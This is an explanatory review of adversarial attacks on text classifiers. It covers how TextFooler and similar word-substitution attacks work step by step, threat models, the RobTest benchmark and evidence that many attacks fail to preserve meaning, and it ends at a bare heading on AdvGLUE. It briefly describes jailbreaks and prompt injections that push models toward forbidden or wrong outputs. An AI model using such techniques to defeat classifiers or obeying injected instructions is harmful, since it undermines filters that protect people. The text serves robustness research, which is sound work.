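# Adversarial attacks on text: flaws in how the problem is defined, and benchmarks that try to match real attacks

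## What an adversarial attack on text is

An adversarial attack on text is a procedure that alters or writes an input so that a language model makes a mistake. The model might be a spam filter, a detector of abusive comments, or a program that sorts film reviews as positive or negative. Researchers call the model under attack the "victim model" and the attacker's change to an original text the "perturbation". They took the idea and its first formal definition from work on images, where the definition makes the most sense.

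### The image case

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took pictures that a neural network labelled correctly and searched for the smallest change in pixel values that would produce a wrong label of their choice. In symbols, this is the smallest r for which f(x + r) = l, where f is the classifier, x the image and l the wrong label. For every network they studied, they found such changes, all very small. In one batch of randomly chosen pictures, the network labelled every altered version an ostrich, although a person could hardly tell the altered pictures from the originals. They named these inputs adversarial examples.

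*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced a quicker method. It changes every pixel by the same small amount, ε, in whichever direction increases the classifier's error. Each change has a negligible effect, but the effects add up across an image's many pixels. In the best-known example, an ε of 0.007, roughly the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image can record, made the classifier label a photograph of a panda as a gibbon.

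Limiting the size of the change keeps it invisible and guarantees that the right answer stays the same, since a panda with invisible noise on it is still a panda. Replacing a picture of a cat with one of a dog would also change the label, but it would reveal no fault in the classifier. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give this as the reason researchers adopted a numerical limit as a stand-in for visual similarity. The general definition never required invisibility, though. An adversarial example is any input that an attacker designs to cause a mistake, and *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) describes the belief that the change must be invisible as a common misunderstanding.

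### The definition for text

Take a classifier f and a text x that f labels correctly, and write y for the true label. The attacker looks for an altered text x* such that

f(x*) ≠ y, subject to constraints that keep x* close to x.

This is the untargeted form, in which any wrong label counts as success. A targeted attack aims for one particular wrong label. The two forms are the same when there are only two labels, as in most work on film reviews.

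The definition needs constraints because, without them, an attack could succeed by replacing a glowing review with a hostile one. In *Is BERT Really Robust?*, Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) replaced the pixel limit with a similarity score and required Sim(x, x*) ≥ ε, so ε became a minimum similarity instead of a maximum change. The score should stand for three human judgments: people give both texts the same label, find the same meaning in them, and find the altered one natural and grammatical.

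Some papers kept the image formula. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency* (Ren, Deng and colleagues, 2019) writes x* = x + Δx and bounds the size of Δx, although one word cannot be subtracted from another. Its method instead requires that the altered text contain no misspellings or grammatical errors and that its meaning not shift much. A year earlier, *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* (Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2018) had noted that the image formula does not apply directly to text. It proposed edit distance, the smallest number of editing operations that turns one text into the other.

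The analogy with images is imperfect because text is discrete. A pixel can become 0.007 brighter, but replacing "good" with even the closest word makes a change the reader can see. *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?*, from the open-source attack library TextAttack, points out that two texts cannot be truly indistinguishable unless they are the same text (NLP is natural language processing). Lookalike letters from other alphabets are a partial exception, since a reader may miss them, but a program that compares character codes will detect them.

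A small change to a text can also change its correct label, which an invisible change to a picture cannot do. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (Zhang, Sheng and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of deleting "not" from a review that calls a film "not worth seeing", so that the review now recommends it. A limit on the number of changed words therefore cannot ensure, as the pixel limit did, both that the change goes unnoticed and that the correct label stays the same. Researchers turned to two looser notions of closeness, which TextAttack distinguishes as visual similarity (the altered text looks almost the same, apart from a few characters) and semantic similarity (the altered text is a paraphrase).

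### Changes to characters, words and sentences

A character-level change alters the spelling. Gao and colleagues change "heart" to "herat" in the sentence "this film has a special place in my heart". A reader can still understand it easily, but many classifiers of the time used a fixed dictionary and treated any word outside it as "unknown", so swapping two letters could hide a word that the classifier depended on.

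Word-level attacks replace whole words, usually with synonyms, as when "perfect" becomes "spotless". Sentence-level attacks paraphrase the text or add a sentence to it. A paraphrase might turn "The film is a joy from start to finish" into "From start to finish, the film is a joy". Zang, Hou and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Attack*, observed that sentence-level attacks could not guarantee that the true label stayed the same, and that character-level attacks were easy to defend against. Most well-known attacks from that period are word-level.

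### TextFooler, step by step

Jin and colleagues introduced TextFooler, a word-level attack. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), which presented the library of the same name, gives a short example. The victim model is a film-review classifier built on BERT, a pre-trained language model. It labels the review "Perfect performance by the actor" positive with 99% confidence. The attack then runs as follows.

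1. **Rank the words.** The program deletes one word at a time and submits what remains: "performance by the actor", "Perfect by the actor", and so on. A word's importance is the resulting drop in the victim model's confidence in the correct label, with an extra term if the deletion alone flips the label. The program then drops stop words such as "by" and "the" from the ranking, because replacing them tends to break the grammar. Suppose that "Perfect" comes out on top, as the result below suggests.
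2. **List synonyms.** The program represents each word as a vector, a list of numbers arranged so that synonyms lie close together. It takes up to 50 of the words nearest to "perfect", provided that their cosine similarity to it (1 means that two vectors point the same way) is above 0.7.
3. **Filter them.** Only candidates with the same part of speech stay in. The program puts each one into the sentence, turns the old and new sentences into vectors with a second model, and discards the candidate if the two sentences fall below a preset similarity.
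4. **Query the victim model.** The program submits every surviving version. If any of them flips the label, it picks the one most similar to the original and stops. Here "Spotless performance by the actor" comes back as negative, with 100% confidence.
5. **Repeat.** If nothing flips the label, the program keeps the substitute that most reduces confidence in the correct label and moves to the next word in the ranking. The attack fails if it runs out of words.

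Jin and colleagues ran this attack on a thousand one-sentence film reviews, averaging about 20 words each. BERT's accuracy fell from 86.0% to 11.5%. The attack changed 16.7% of the words and used 166 queries per review. Ranking the words matters a great deal, since accuracy fell only to 68.3% when the same share of words was changed at random. The sentence-similarity filter weakens the attack, and without it accuracy fell to 6.2%. Bad substitutes still get through the filter. One of the paper's examples replaces "shows" with "testify", producing a man who "testify the ransom money", and later evaluations found that changes of meaning were common.

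### Other attacks of 2018 to 2020

Several other attacks from these years recur in the literature, and most are variations on the same loop.

DeepWordBug, from Gao and colleagues, scores words in a similar way, then misspells the most important ones by swapping, substituting, deleting or inserting letters. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) presents a genetic attack that keeps a population of altered texts, combines the ones closest to flipping the label, and adds synonym swaps in each generation. PWWS, from Ren and colleagues, takes synonyms from the lexical database WordNet and orders the replacements by combining how much each word matters with how far its best synonym shifts the classifier's output. *BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) gets its substitutes from BERT, which proposes words that fit the context.

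Published attacks are similar enough that Morris and colleagues could rebuild 16 of them from a shared set of parts. They describe every attack by four components. The goal function determines whether the attack has succeeded, the constraints determine which altered texts are valid, the transformation generates candidates, and the search method selects among them. In TextFooler, the goal is a flipped label, the constraints are similarity and part-of-speech filters, the transformation is a synonym swap, and the search method is a ranked word-by-word search. DeepWordBug has much the same search method but a different transformation and an edit-distance constraint. Morris and colleagues note that new attacks often add only one or two new parts to old ones.

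Studies limit perturbations in different ways, so two studies can both report "small" perturbations and mean different things. *Rethinking Textual Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Language Models* (Wang, Bao and colleagues, 2022) lists the measures in use, including the similarity of sentence vectors, the share of words changed, the number of new grammar errors, edit distance, and perplexity (how improbable a language model rates the text).

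### What the attacker can see

Attacks also differ in how much access to the victim model they need. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's internal parameters and can calculate which change to the input would harm its prediction most. With score-based access, the attacker can only submit texts and see the model's confidence scores, such as "positive, 99%". Decision-based access, or hard-label access, gives only the final decision, such as positive or negative. Zang and colleagues add blind attacks, which use no information about the victim model and usually succeed less often.

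Papers often call any attack without white-box access "black-box", which hides a large difference between seeing the victim model's confidence scores and seeing only its predicted label. TextFooler, DeepWordBug, PWWS, BERT-Attack and the genetic attack all need scores, because they use small changes in confidence to guide their search. An attacker who sees only the label "positive" learns very little from a substitution that lowers the confidence from 99% to 80%, and it is doubtful how often real attackers can see the scores.

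### How studies score an attack

An example from TextAttack shows how the four numbers reported in most papers relate. DeepWordBug attacked a film-review classifier on 200 reviews. The classifier had already misclassified 43, so the attack skipped those and tried the other 157. It changed the classifier's label on 128 and failed on 29.

The attack success rate is the share of attempted cases in which the attack met its goal, here 128 out of 157, or 81.5%. Accuracy after attack is the share of all 200 reviews that the classifier labelled correctly and on which the attack failed, here 29, or 14.5%. Because it counts all the reviews, accuracy after attack depends partly on how good the classifier was to begin with, and a poor classifier ends up with a low figure even if the attack does little. The remaining two numbers measure effort. On average, the attack changed 15.5% of the words and made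 32.7 queries per example.

No single number settles which attack is better. Li and colleagues compared three attacks on a BERT classifier that labelled 90.9% of a set of longer film reviews correctly before any attack:

| Attack | Accuracy after attack | Words changed | Queries per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Attack | 11.4% | 4.4% | 454 |
| TextFooler | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
| Genetic attack | 45.7% | 4.9% | 6,493 |

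The genetic attack changes fewer words than TextFooler, but it needs nearly six times as many queries and leaves the classifier far more accurate. Its figures come from only 50 reviews, compared with 1,000 for the other two attacks. All three attacks submit hundreds or thousands of versions of a single review.

These attacks are now dated, as are the models they targeted. The BERT model that Jin and colleagues attacked had 110 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. But tests of chatbots still use the same kinds of goal functions, constraints, transformations and search methods. *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks* (2025) describes recent attacks on large language models that still work at different levels of the text and rely on either the model's confidence scores or its decisions alone. The goal function and the constraints have changed the most. A jailbreak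 is a prompt that gets a chatbot to give an answer it is trained to refuse. As Rando and colleagues point out, it has no original text to stay close to, and its success depends on a judgement about whether a free-form answer is harmful.

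## What attacks are studied for, and why the purpose changes the definition

Researchers attack language models for several reasons, and the reason determines what the attacker should be allowed to do. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, distinguish four purposes. Security research looks for ways real attackers could defeat a deployed model. Evaluation measures how well a model copes with inputs unlike its training data. Explanation uses the changes that flip a prediction to work out what the prediction depended on. Data augmentation adds altered texts to the training data to make the model more accurate or harder to fool.

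Chen and colleagues argue that most papers used one definition for all four purposes. As a result, many claimed to reveal security problems based on experiments that had little to do with security.

### What each purpose requires

Someone trying to post an insult on a site with an automatic filter sees only whether the comment appears. The comment has to get past the filter and still be insulting. For attacks like this, Chen and colleagues put three goals first: fooling the detector, preserving the message, and using few queries and little computation. Keeping changes small and prose fluent comes second. They accept that spam and fake news work better when they read naturally, but they would sacrifice fluency where it conflicts with the other goals.

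A developer testing a model before release, by contrast, has the model's parameters and can use any of them to find weaknesses. The altered texts should resemble what users will write, so obvious typos are acceptable. An exhaustive search for the one misspelling that breaks the model is less relevant, because ordinary users are not searching for it.

Someone making training data also has full access, but needs small changes that keep the label correct. If a program turns "I love this film" into "I hate this film" and keeps the label "positive", the model trains on a wrong label. Chen and colleagues therefore keep the limit on perturbations for this purpose but treat it as less important for security.

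They say little about using attacks to explain a model's behavior, but similar reasoning applies. The researcher has access to the model and wants as few changes as possible, because if a label flips after ten substitutions, the researcher can't tell which of the ten mattered.

Most of the well-known attacks assume score-based access, in which the attacker sees the model's confidence scores. That is more than an outsider usually gets, which is only the model's decision. The model's owner also has the parameters, so an attack that uses only scores ignores information the owner could use. Chen and colleagues conclude that research on such attacks may be of limited significance for either group. They note as an exception that some testers deliberately treat their own model as a black box and study only its behaviour.

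### Threat models and motivating examples

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) made a more general version of this argument four years earlier, mainly about images. It argued that anyone who claims to improve security needs a threat model, which describes the attacker's goals, knowledge, abilities and resources, and that the threat model needs at least one convincing example from a real system.

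Gilmer and colleagues found that well over fifty papers on defences used much the same rules. The attacker receives a randomly chosen image and may change its pixels up to a fixed limit. The usual motivating example was a stop sign, subtly altered so that a self-driving car misreads it. They point out that a person with this goal could knock the sign over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works every time.

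To replace these rules, they describe five "action spaces", or sets of inputs that an attacker may use:

- Indistinguishable perturbation: the attacker receives a starting input and may make only changes that a person cannot detect. Gilmer and colleagues found no compelling real case that required this.
- Content-preserving perturbation: the attacker receives a starting input and may change it in any way that keeps its content. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match can crop the picture quite visibly, because the viewers want the stream to survive too.
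- Non-suspicious input: the attacker may create anything that looks real to a person. An example is a voicemail that sounds innocent but triggers a voice assistant.
- Content-constrained input: the attacker may create anything that carries the required content or does the required job. Malware has to run, and spam has to deliver its advertisement.
- Unconstrained input: the attacker may submit anything at all, such as whatever object will unlock a stolen phone that uses face recognition.

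The items in the list differ in what the input must still achieve after the attack and in who supplies the starting point. Most studies of text take their starting points from a test set without discussing that choice.

The attacker's goal can change what a result means. Suppose an attack gets 2% of the spam messages in a test set past a filter. The filter is nearly safe against a spammer who must send one particular message, but most spammers can write a different one. If each message has an independent 2% chance of getting through, the probability that at least one of 100 does is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%.

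Gilmer and colleagues describe an extreme case, the "test set attack", in which the attacker changes nothing and hopes that the model will misclassify the input. Every defence they surveyed was vulnerable because each made some ordinary errors. Several defences increased the ordinary error rate, which made the models more vulnerable to this attack than they were with no defence. Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of the paper, partly disagreed. He thought the number of errors usually matters less for security than whether attackers can find them easily and exploit them repeatedly.

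### Four attackers compared

Four cases show how much attackers on text differ. Gilmer and colleagues discuss spam. They also describe a "content troll", who wants to get any objectionable material onto a social media service and is close to the abusive commenter. The student is another case.

| Attacker | Who supplies the starting text | Who reads the result | Action space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spammer | The spammer | A recipient, who must act on it | Content-constrained |
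| Abusive commenter | The commenter | A target, who must understand it | Content-constrained, or content-preserving if one exact message matters |
| Student evading a plagiarism checker | The author of the copied source | A teacher, who must not suspect it | Content-preserving and non-suspicious |
| Chatbot user seeking a forbidden answer | The user | Usually only the model | Unconstrained |

The student's case comes closest to the standard definition of an adversarial attack on text, since it has a fixed original and a reader who must not notice anything odd, but the definition still fits badly. The teacher reads the essay without the source beside it, so the essay has to look like a student's work but doesn't have to resemble the source. A very small change would also be useless, because the checker would still find the match.

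Spam and abuse look alike in the table, but their readers react differently to altered text. A recipient who notices strange spelling in an email about a bank account may delete it. The target of an insult can notice strange spelling and still be hurt, so an abusive commenter can make much cruder changes than a spammer. A study that requires both to write naturally is roughly realistic about the spammer but restricts the commenter for no reason.

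For attacks on chatbots, the constraint is on the output instead of the input. The user can type nonsense, a story or a hundred pages of examples, and the attack succeeds if the answer contains the forbidden information. Rando and colleagues note that some limit is still necessary, because a user who asks a model to repeat a harmful passage has not found a meaningful new weakness.

### Small changes as a research problem

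A good reply to all this is that much of the research never needed a real attacker. The first work on adversarial images had no security motivation. It reported a surprising fact about neural networks, which researchers can study for its own sake.

In *Unsolved research problems vs. real-world threat models* (2019), Catherine Olsson finds many of the usual justifications for studying adversarial examples too literal, but considers the examples well worth studying as a proof of concept. If a system is safe only so long as its classifier never makes an obvious mistake, one small-perturbation example is enough to show that the system is unsafe. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher known for breaking published defences, makes a similar point in the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*: nobody is going to make an image classifier label a cat as guacamole, but the fact that it is possible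 points to something fundamental about machine learning.

Rando and colleagues add a practical reason, which is that a narrow, formal problem lets researchers compare methods and measure progress, whereas "make the model say something harmful" does not. They argue that if the field cannot solve the narrow problem, it has little hope of solving the broad one. They accept both real-world security and scientific understanding as reasons to study attacks, and ask researchers to state in each paper which one applies.

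This reply justifies studying small perturbations, drawing conclusions about how models work, and rejecting a claim that a model never makes a certain kind of mistake. It does not support claims about how likely an attack is, which attack is most dangerous, or whether a defence will protect a working spam filter, because those depend on what attackers do.

Researchers also cannot assume that a solution to the narrow problem will work against other attacks. Gilmer and colleagues tested a defence built to withstand small pixel changes, the best available for a standard set of handwritten digits. Their attack altered only the background, leaving every digit legible, and the defence failed every time. An even simpler attack, which drew a line across the image at a random angle, found an error after a median of six queries, with no knowledge of the model.

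The reply is also weaker for text than for images. Goodfellow and colleagues chose small pixel changes partly as a convenient toy problem, which a program can score without human judgment. Synonym swaps can change the correct label, so a researcher who studies them as a toy problem gives up realism and still has to check by hand whether each apparent success kept the label the same.

Even a defence that works may not be worth deploying. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, give a simple model of the trade-off. Let A be the accuracy of an ordinary model, p the share of inputs that are attacks, and z the accuracy lost by making the model robust. They assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, and that the robust model errs on attacks only as often as on anything else. If all errors cost the same, the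 error rates are:

ordinary model: 1 − A + pA

robust model: 1 − A + z

The robust model is therefore better only if z is less than pA. With 95% accuracy and attacks making up 1% of inputs, it must lose less than 0.95 percentage points of accuracy. The calculation leaves out the extra cost of training, which would make the robust model even less attractive. The result would also change greatly if a successful attack did far more harm than an ordinary error, as it might in fraud. Raff and colleagues conclude that most applications may have no immediate need for robust models, but they too see separate value in studying models under a "lab" threat model.

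### RobTest: a repair for evaluation

Many of the researchers who set out the four purposes later proposed a standard test for one of them. *From Adversarial Arms Race to Model-centric Evaluation* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2023) presents RobTest, a toolkit developers can use to test how robust their own models are. Previously, a developer would choose an attack more or less by intuition and get a single accuracy figure, from which they could infer little about how the model would handle any other kind of input.

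RobTest standardises the choice of attacks. It covers eight kinds of change:

- to characters: typos, lookalike letters, and misspellings that sound right;
- to words: synonyms, other words that fit the context, and changes of inflection such as "watch" to "watched";
- to sentences: altered syntax, and irrelevant text added at the end.

The toolkit tags each kind of change by who is likely to make it. Character changes may come from ordinary users or attackers, added irrelevant text comes only from attackers, and the rest come only from ordinary users. It doesn't require changes to be imperceptible, since real users make visible mistakes.

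It also standardises scoring and access to the model. A test can follow fixed rules with no information from the model, or it can use the model's confidence scores or its gradients (calculations that show how each part of the input affects the output). The program generates at least 100 altered versions of every original text at each level of change. The average score is the share of versions that the model classifies correctly. The worst-case score is the share of original texts for which the model classifies every version correctly.

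Chen and colleagues tried this on RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, with film reviews, news stories and toxic comments. The smaller RoBERTa model classified 95.3% of the unaltered film reviews correctly. With attacker-style typos in 5% of the characters, its scores were as follows:

| How the program placed the typos | Average score | Worst-case score |
|---|---|---|
| By fixed rules | 90.1% | 35.5% |
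| Guided by confidence scores | 71.7% | 66.3% |

Using confidence scores to guide an attack makes the typical altered text more harmful but the worst case less severe. Chen and colleagues suggest that this is because guided attacks keep changing the same few important words and so explore fewer possibilities. The stronger method therefore depends on whether the developer is worried about a careless user or a persistent attacker. Chen and colleagues also found that robustness varied substantially between the eight kinds of change, which supports their criticism of relying on one attack. On the film reviews, the larger RoBERTa model did better on all eight.

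Their results complicate the earlier objection to score-based access. In pilot experiments, they found no advantage in using gradients to decide which words to change, so they ran only the rule-based and score-based tests. They also accept that gradients can require too much computation for very large models. A model's owner may therefore have good reason to use only the scores, even with full access to the model.

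The treatment of meaning is less convincing. RobTest doesn't try to discard altered texts that have lost their original meaning. It gives lightly altered texts more weight, on the theory that they are more likely to be valid. The program works from the most heavily altered texts to the least, updating a running score V with each new result θ:

V(new) = βV(old) + (1 − β)θ

When β is 0.5, the lightest level of change counts for half the final score and the next lightest for a quarter. The worst-case score for rule-based typos is 21.4%. The paper recommends a smaller β for high-stakes uses, to emphasise heavily altered texts, but in this formula a smaller β gives those texts less weight.

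Three annotators judged 50 successful attacks of each kind at each level, and their verdicts only partly support the theory. Among attacker-style typos, 96% of the altered texts were valid when 5% of the characters had changed, and 26% were valid when 30% had. But for synonyms, only 44% were valid at the lightest level. Weighting by amount of change cannot fix the synonym test, because most of the lightest changes are already invalid.

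RobTest is a clear improvement on picking one attack, and it suits its purpose better than the standard definition does. It is harder to say whether it is realistic, because the tags record the designers' judgment about who makes which changes, and the paper has no count of how often users or attackers make them. A model with a high average score handles RobTest's typos well, but it may not handle its own users' typos as well.

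### How recent papers state their purpose

Some recent papers choose their methods to suit a definite purpose. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) studies how to train models that score texts, such as those that rank search results or grade a chatbot's answers. Its attacks are designed to produce unjustified increases in a text's score. One of them uses the model's parameters, which is reasonable because whoever trains the model has them. *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks* studies how to alter test questions so that one chosen model's results change while other models' results mostly do not. This requires a new measure of success, because an attack that fools every model equally does not achieve that aim.

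Others mix purposes in the way Chen and colleagues (2022) described. *PivotAttack* (Liang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) presents a decision-based attack and calls this kind of access the most "realistic scenario". *LBA* (Guo, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker's circumstances in more detail, noting that most commercial services hide confidence scores, that queries cost money, and that a flood of similar inputs might expose the attacker.

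Both groups then test on reviews and topic classification, and Liang and colleagues add a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Both also try to keep the changes inconspicuous, and Guo and colleagues write that adversarial texts must by definition be imperceptible to humans. Neither group says in its introduction who would want a classifier to misclassify a restaurant review. They assume an attacker with realistic access but don't give that attacker a realistic goal. Their results can still show which search method needs fewer queries, but not how much danger a deployed system is in.

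*Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms* (2025) describes the field as testing the robustness of models "against manipulative inputs", which could mean either evaluation or security. *DecisionRobust* (2026), a benchmark for models that make decisions from text and images, separates the two more clearly. It uses older attacks such as TextFooler and DeepWordBug to edit the text. It also includes a separate set of prompt injections, which leave the original text intact and add instructions that push the model towards a chosen wrong answer. The injections correspond to a recognisable attacker, while the edits are easier to justify as a test of general robustness.

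Researchers who do present their work as security research often don't follow the standard practices of computer security. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (Lent, Galinkin and colleagues, 2025) examined 80 peer-reviewed papers on the security of language technology and found that neither minimising harm nor warning the maker of a vulnerable product before publication was widely adopted. This may be partly because many of these attacks don't target a product, so there is no outside maker to warn, as when researchers attack a classifier trained in their own laboratory on public film reviews.

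## Whether the altered text keeps its meaning

A changed prediction is a mistake only if the correct label has stayed the same. One film review praised a team who "deliver a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride". TextFooler replaced the last part with "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", and the classifier's prediction changed from positive to negative. Most readers would probably also judge the altered review to be negative, so the new prediction is probably not a mistake.

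Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, give this example and test how often attacks break the rules they claim to follow. Their definition uses a goal function G and constraints C₁ to Cₙ, as TextAttack does, and each is either true or false. For a model F, a correctly classified text x and an altered version x*, the attack succeeds only if

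G(F, x*) and C₁(x, x*) and … and Cₙ(x, x*)

are all true, so a flipped label satisfies only the first condition. Morris and colleagues sort the constraints into four kinds, and show how Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" could break each one:

- Semantics: the meaning must stay the same. Changing "summer's" to "winter's" breaks this.
- Grammaticality: the change must not introduce errors, such as "Shall I compares thee".
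- Overlap: the two texts must share most of their characters. Heavy respelling, with "5umm3r's" for "summer's", breaks this.
- Non-suspicion: the text must look unmodified. "Am I gonna compare thee" keeps the meaning and is grammatical, but nobody would expect it from Shakespeare.

Attacks that misspell words give up grammaticality from the start, while synonym attacks such as TextFooler aim to satisfy all four constraints.

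The semantics constraint is usually meant to keep the correct label the same, and it nearly always does. Morris and colleagues mention an exception, the task of telling modern English from Shakespeare's, where replacing "why" with "wherefore" preserves the meaning but changes the correct label.

### Human ratings and grammar checks

Morris and colleagues examined TextFooler and the genetic attack, two attacks presented as preserving meaning and grammar. For each combination of attack and dataset, they took 100 successful attacks and collected ten ratings of each from crowd workers. The workers saw the original and altered texts side by side, with the differences highlighted, and rated their agreement that the changes "preserve the original meaning" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Morris and colleagues set the threshold at an average of 4, or "agree".

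Raters gave TextFooler an average score of 3.28 and the genetic attack 2.70, where 3 meant "not sure". They were therefore undecided overall about whether TextFooler kept the meaning, and leaned toward saying the genetic attack did not. The raters also often disagreed with each other. On average, only about five of the ten chose the most common answer.

LanguageTool, a free proofreading program, found more grammar errors in the altered text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's examples and 32% of the genetic attack's. Many were errors that people rarely make. Across 3,115 examples, the number of plural words preceded by "a" or "an" rose from 20 to 294. In a separate test, judges correctly identified whether short reviews of films were real or altered by a computer 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

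### What happens when the constraints are tightened

TextFooler has filters meant to preserve meaning, but Morris and colleagues suspected they were too loose. To find better settings, they asked people whether swapping one word for another would generally preserve a sentence's meaning, and chose a minimum word similarity of 0.9. They give TextFooler's minimum as 0.5, although its paper gives 0.7. They then generated examples at several levels of sentence similarity and had people rate them. Raters agreed, on average, that examples at 0.98 preserved the meaning. Morris and colleagues measured sentence similarity with a different model from TextFooler's, so 0.98 is not directly comparable with TextFooler's sentence threshold.

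TFAdjusted, a new version of the attack, keeps TextFooler's search method but uses the two thresholds and the grammar checker. Its success rate against BERT classifiers was far lower than TextFooler's.

| Test set | Success with TextFooler's constraints | Success with tightened constraints |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB (long film reviews) | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| MR (one-sentence film reviews) | 86.6% | 10.6% |
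| SNLI (sentence pairs) | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MNLI (sentence pairs) | 95.1% | 14.8% |

Average ratings for meaning rose to 4.06 on IMDB, 4.18 on MR and 3.94 on Yelp, the last slightly below the required rating. The word threshold accounted for most of the drop in attack success. Removing it alone brought the success rate on IMDB back up to 87.1%, compared with 45.0% when only the sentence threshold was removed and 15.0% when only the grammar checker was removed.

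A threshold strict enough to give a good average also rejects some acceptable changes, so we can't conclude that 71 of every 85 successes on IMDB were false. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) make this objection in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, because their own raters accepted some substitutions with lower similarity scores. They still agree that BERT is much more robust than the attack papers suggest.

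The quality of the examples also matters for training. Morris and colleagues ran both versions of the attack on 9,595 film reviews from a training set. TextFooler produced 7,382 adversarial examples and TFAdjusted produced 825. Adding TextFooler's examples to the training data made the classifier slightly less accurate on ordinary reviews, while adding TFAdjusted's made it slightly more accurate. Neither set made it significantly harder to attack.

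### Comparing attacks under equal constraints

Loose constraints can also make one attack look better than another. Jin and colleagues reported that TextFooler beat the genetic attack, for instance by 95.8% to 70.0% on SNLI. But the two attacks differed in their constraints as well as their search methods. According to Morris and colleagues, the genetic attack required a word similarity of 0.75, and TextFooler only 0.5. TextFooler could therefore try substitutes that the genetic attack had to reject.

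To separate the two explanations, they ran each search method under each set of constraints, on 1,000 one-sentence film reviews.

| Constraints | TextFooler's search | Genetic search |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler's | 91.1% success, 77.0 queries | 95.0% success, 3,225.7 queries |
| Tightened | 10.6% success, 27.1 queries | 12.0% success, 4,431.6 queries |

The genetic search beat TextFooler under both sets of constraints, so TextFooler's reported lead came from its looser constraints. The margin under the tightened constraints is only about 14 reviews in a thousand, which could be chance. The margin under the looser ones is more convincing, although the paper elsewhere gives TextFooler's success rate on this dataset as 86.6% instead of 91.1%, a difference as large as the margin. The genetic search also needs about 42 times as many queries in one comparison and 164 times as many in the other,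 so it is hard to call it the better method for an attacker who pays for queries.

Changing the constraints moved the success rate by about 80 percentage points, while changing the search method moved it by less than four. An attack's success rate therefore means little without its constraints. Hauser and colleagues also found that constraints had a large effect on other attacks. PWWS, which had no similarity filter, fooled a BERT news classifier in 65.0% of attempts. When they added a minimum word similarity of 0.5, which is lenient by Morris and colleagues' standard, its success rate fell to 16.4%. BERT-Attack's success rate fell from 79.4% to 20.7%.

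### Why similarity scores are weak guards

A stricter similarity threshold helps only if the score measures whether the meaning is the same. Liang, Peng and colleagues (2025) point out in *SECA* that similar texts aren't always equivalent. "What is the value of p in 24 = 2p?" is very similar to the same question about 24 = 3p, but the answers are 12 and 8. In a long text, changing a single word also barely affects the score, even if it changes the meaning.

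Sentence scores can also be high for words that fit the context but change the meaning. Hauser and colleagues tested BAE, an attack much like BERT-Attack but with a far stricter sentence threshold (0.936 instead of 0.2). Raters accepted only 3% of BAE's substitutions, compared with 7% of BERT-Attack's. Higher scores did go with better ratings across all the substitutions they tested, but a high score doesn't guarantee that a substitution keeps the meaning.

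The similarity score usually comes from a neural network, which an attack can fool just as it fools the victim model. Morris (2020) gives an example in *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples*, where the victim model judges whether one sentence follows from another. Given "Two bearded men sit side by side", the model correctly decides that "Two men are sitting down" follows. An attack changes the second sentence to "Two women are standing down", and the model correctly reports a contradiction. But the Universal Sentence Encoder, the similarity model in TextFooler, gives the two versions a score of 0.93. Most attacks would accept that score and record an error by the victim model, when the similarity model made the error. Morris calls such texts second-order adversarial examples.

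Morris attacked the filters directly to see how easily they fail. The attack replaced at least three words with their antonyms, avoiding words too improbable in context, and succeeded if the similarity score stayed above the threshold. According to one review, a film might please "those who love" a certain kind of movie but would disgust young science fiction fans. The attack changed "please" to "displease", "love" to "hate" and "young" to "old", and the encoder still scored the pair at 0.92.

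Morris then compared filters by plotting the successes of an ordinary synonym attack against those of the antonym attack as the threshold varied. The area under this curve, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, is higher when a filter lets through many real adversarial examples before it lets through false ones. Across nine combinations of dataset and victim model, the Universal Sentence Encoder scored between 0.38 and 0.73. BERTScore scored between 0.29 and 0.59, and was lower in every combination. BERTScore had been better at recognising paraphrases in a set of deliberately confusing sentence pairs, so a good result on a paraphrase test did not predict which filter would work better against attacks.

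The ordinary attack succeeded more than twice as often as the antonym attack, and Morris takes this as a sign that most published adversarial examples may be real ones. The comparison is loose, because the antonym attack had to change three words and the ordinary attack could stop after one. It also doesn't account for the search, which tries many substitutions and keeps the ones that flip the label. A substitution that reverses the meaning is more likely to flip a good classifier's label than a true synonym is, so meaning-changing substitutions that the filter missed will be more common among the successes than among all the candidates.

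### AdvGLUE's human filter

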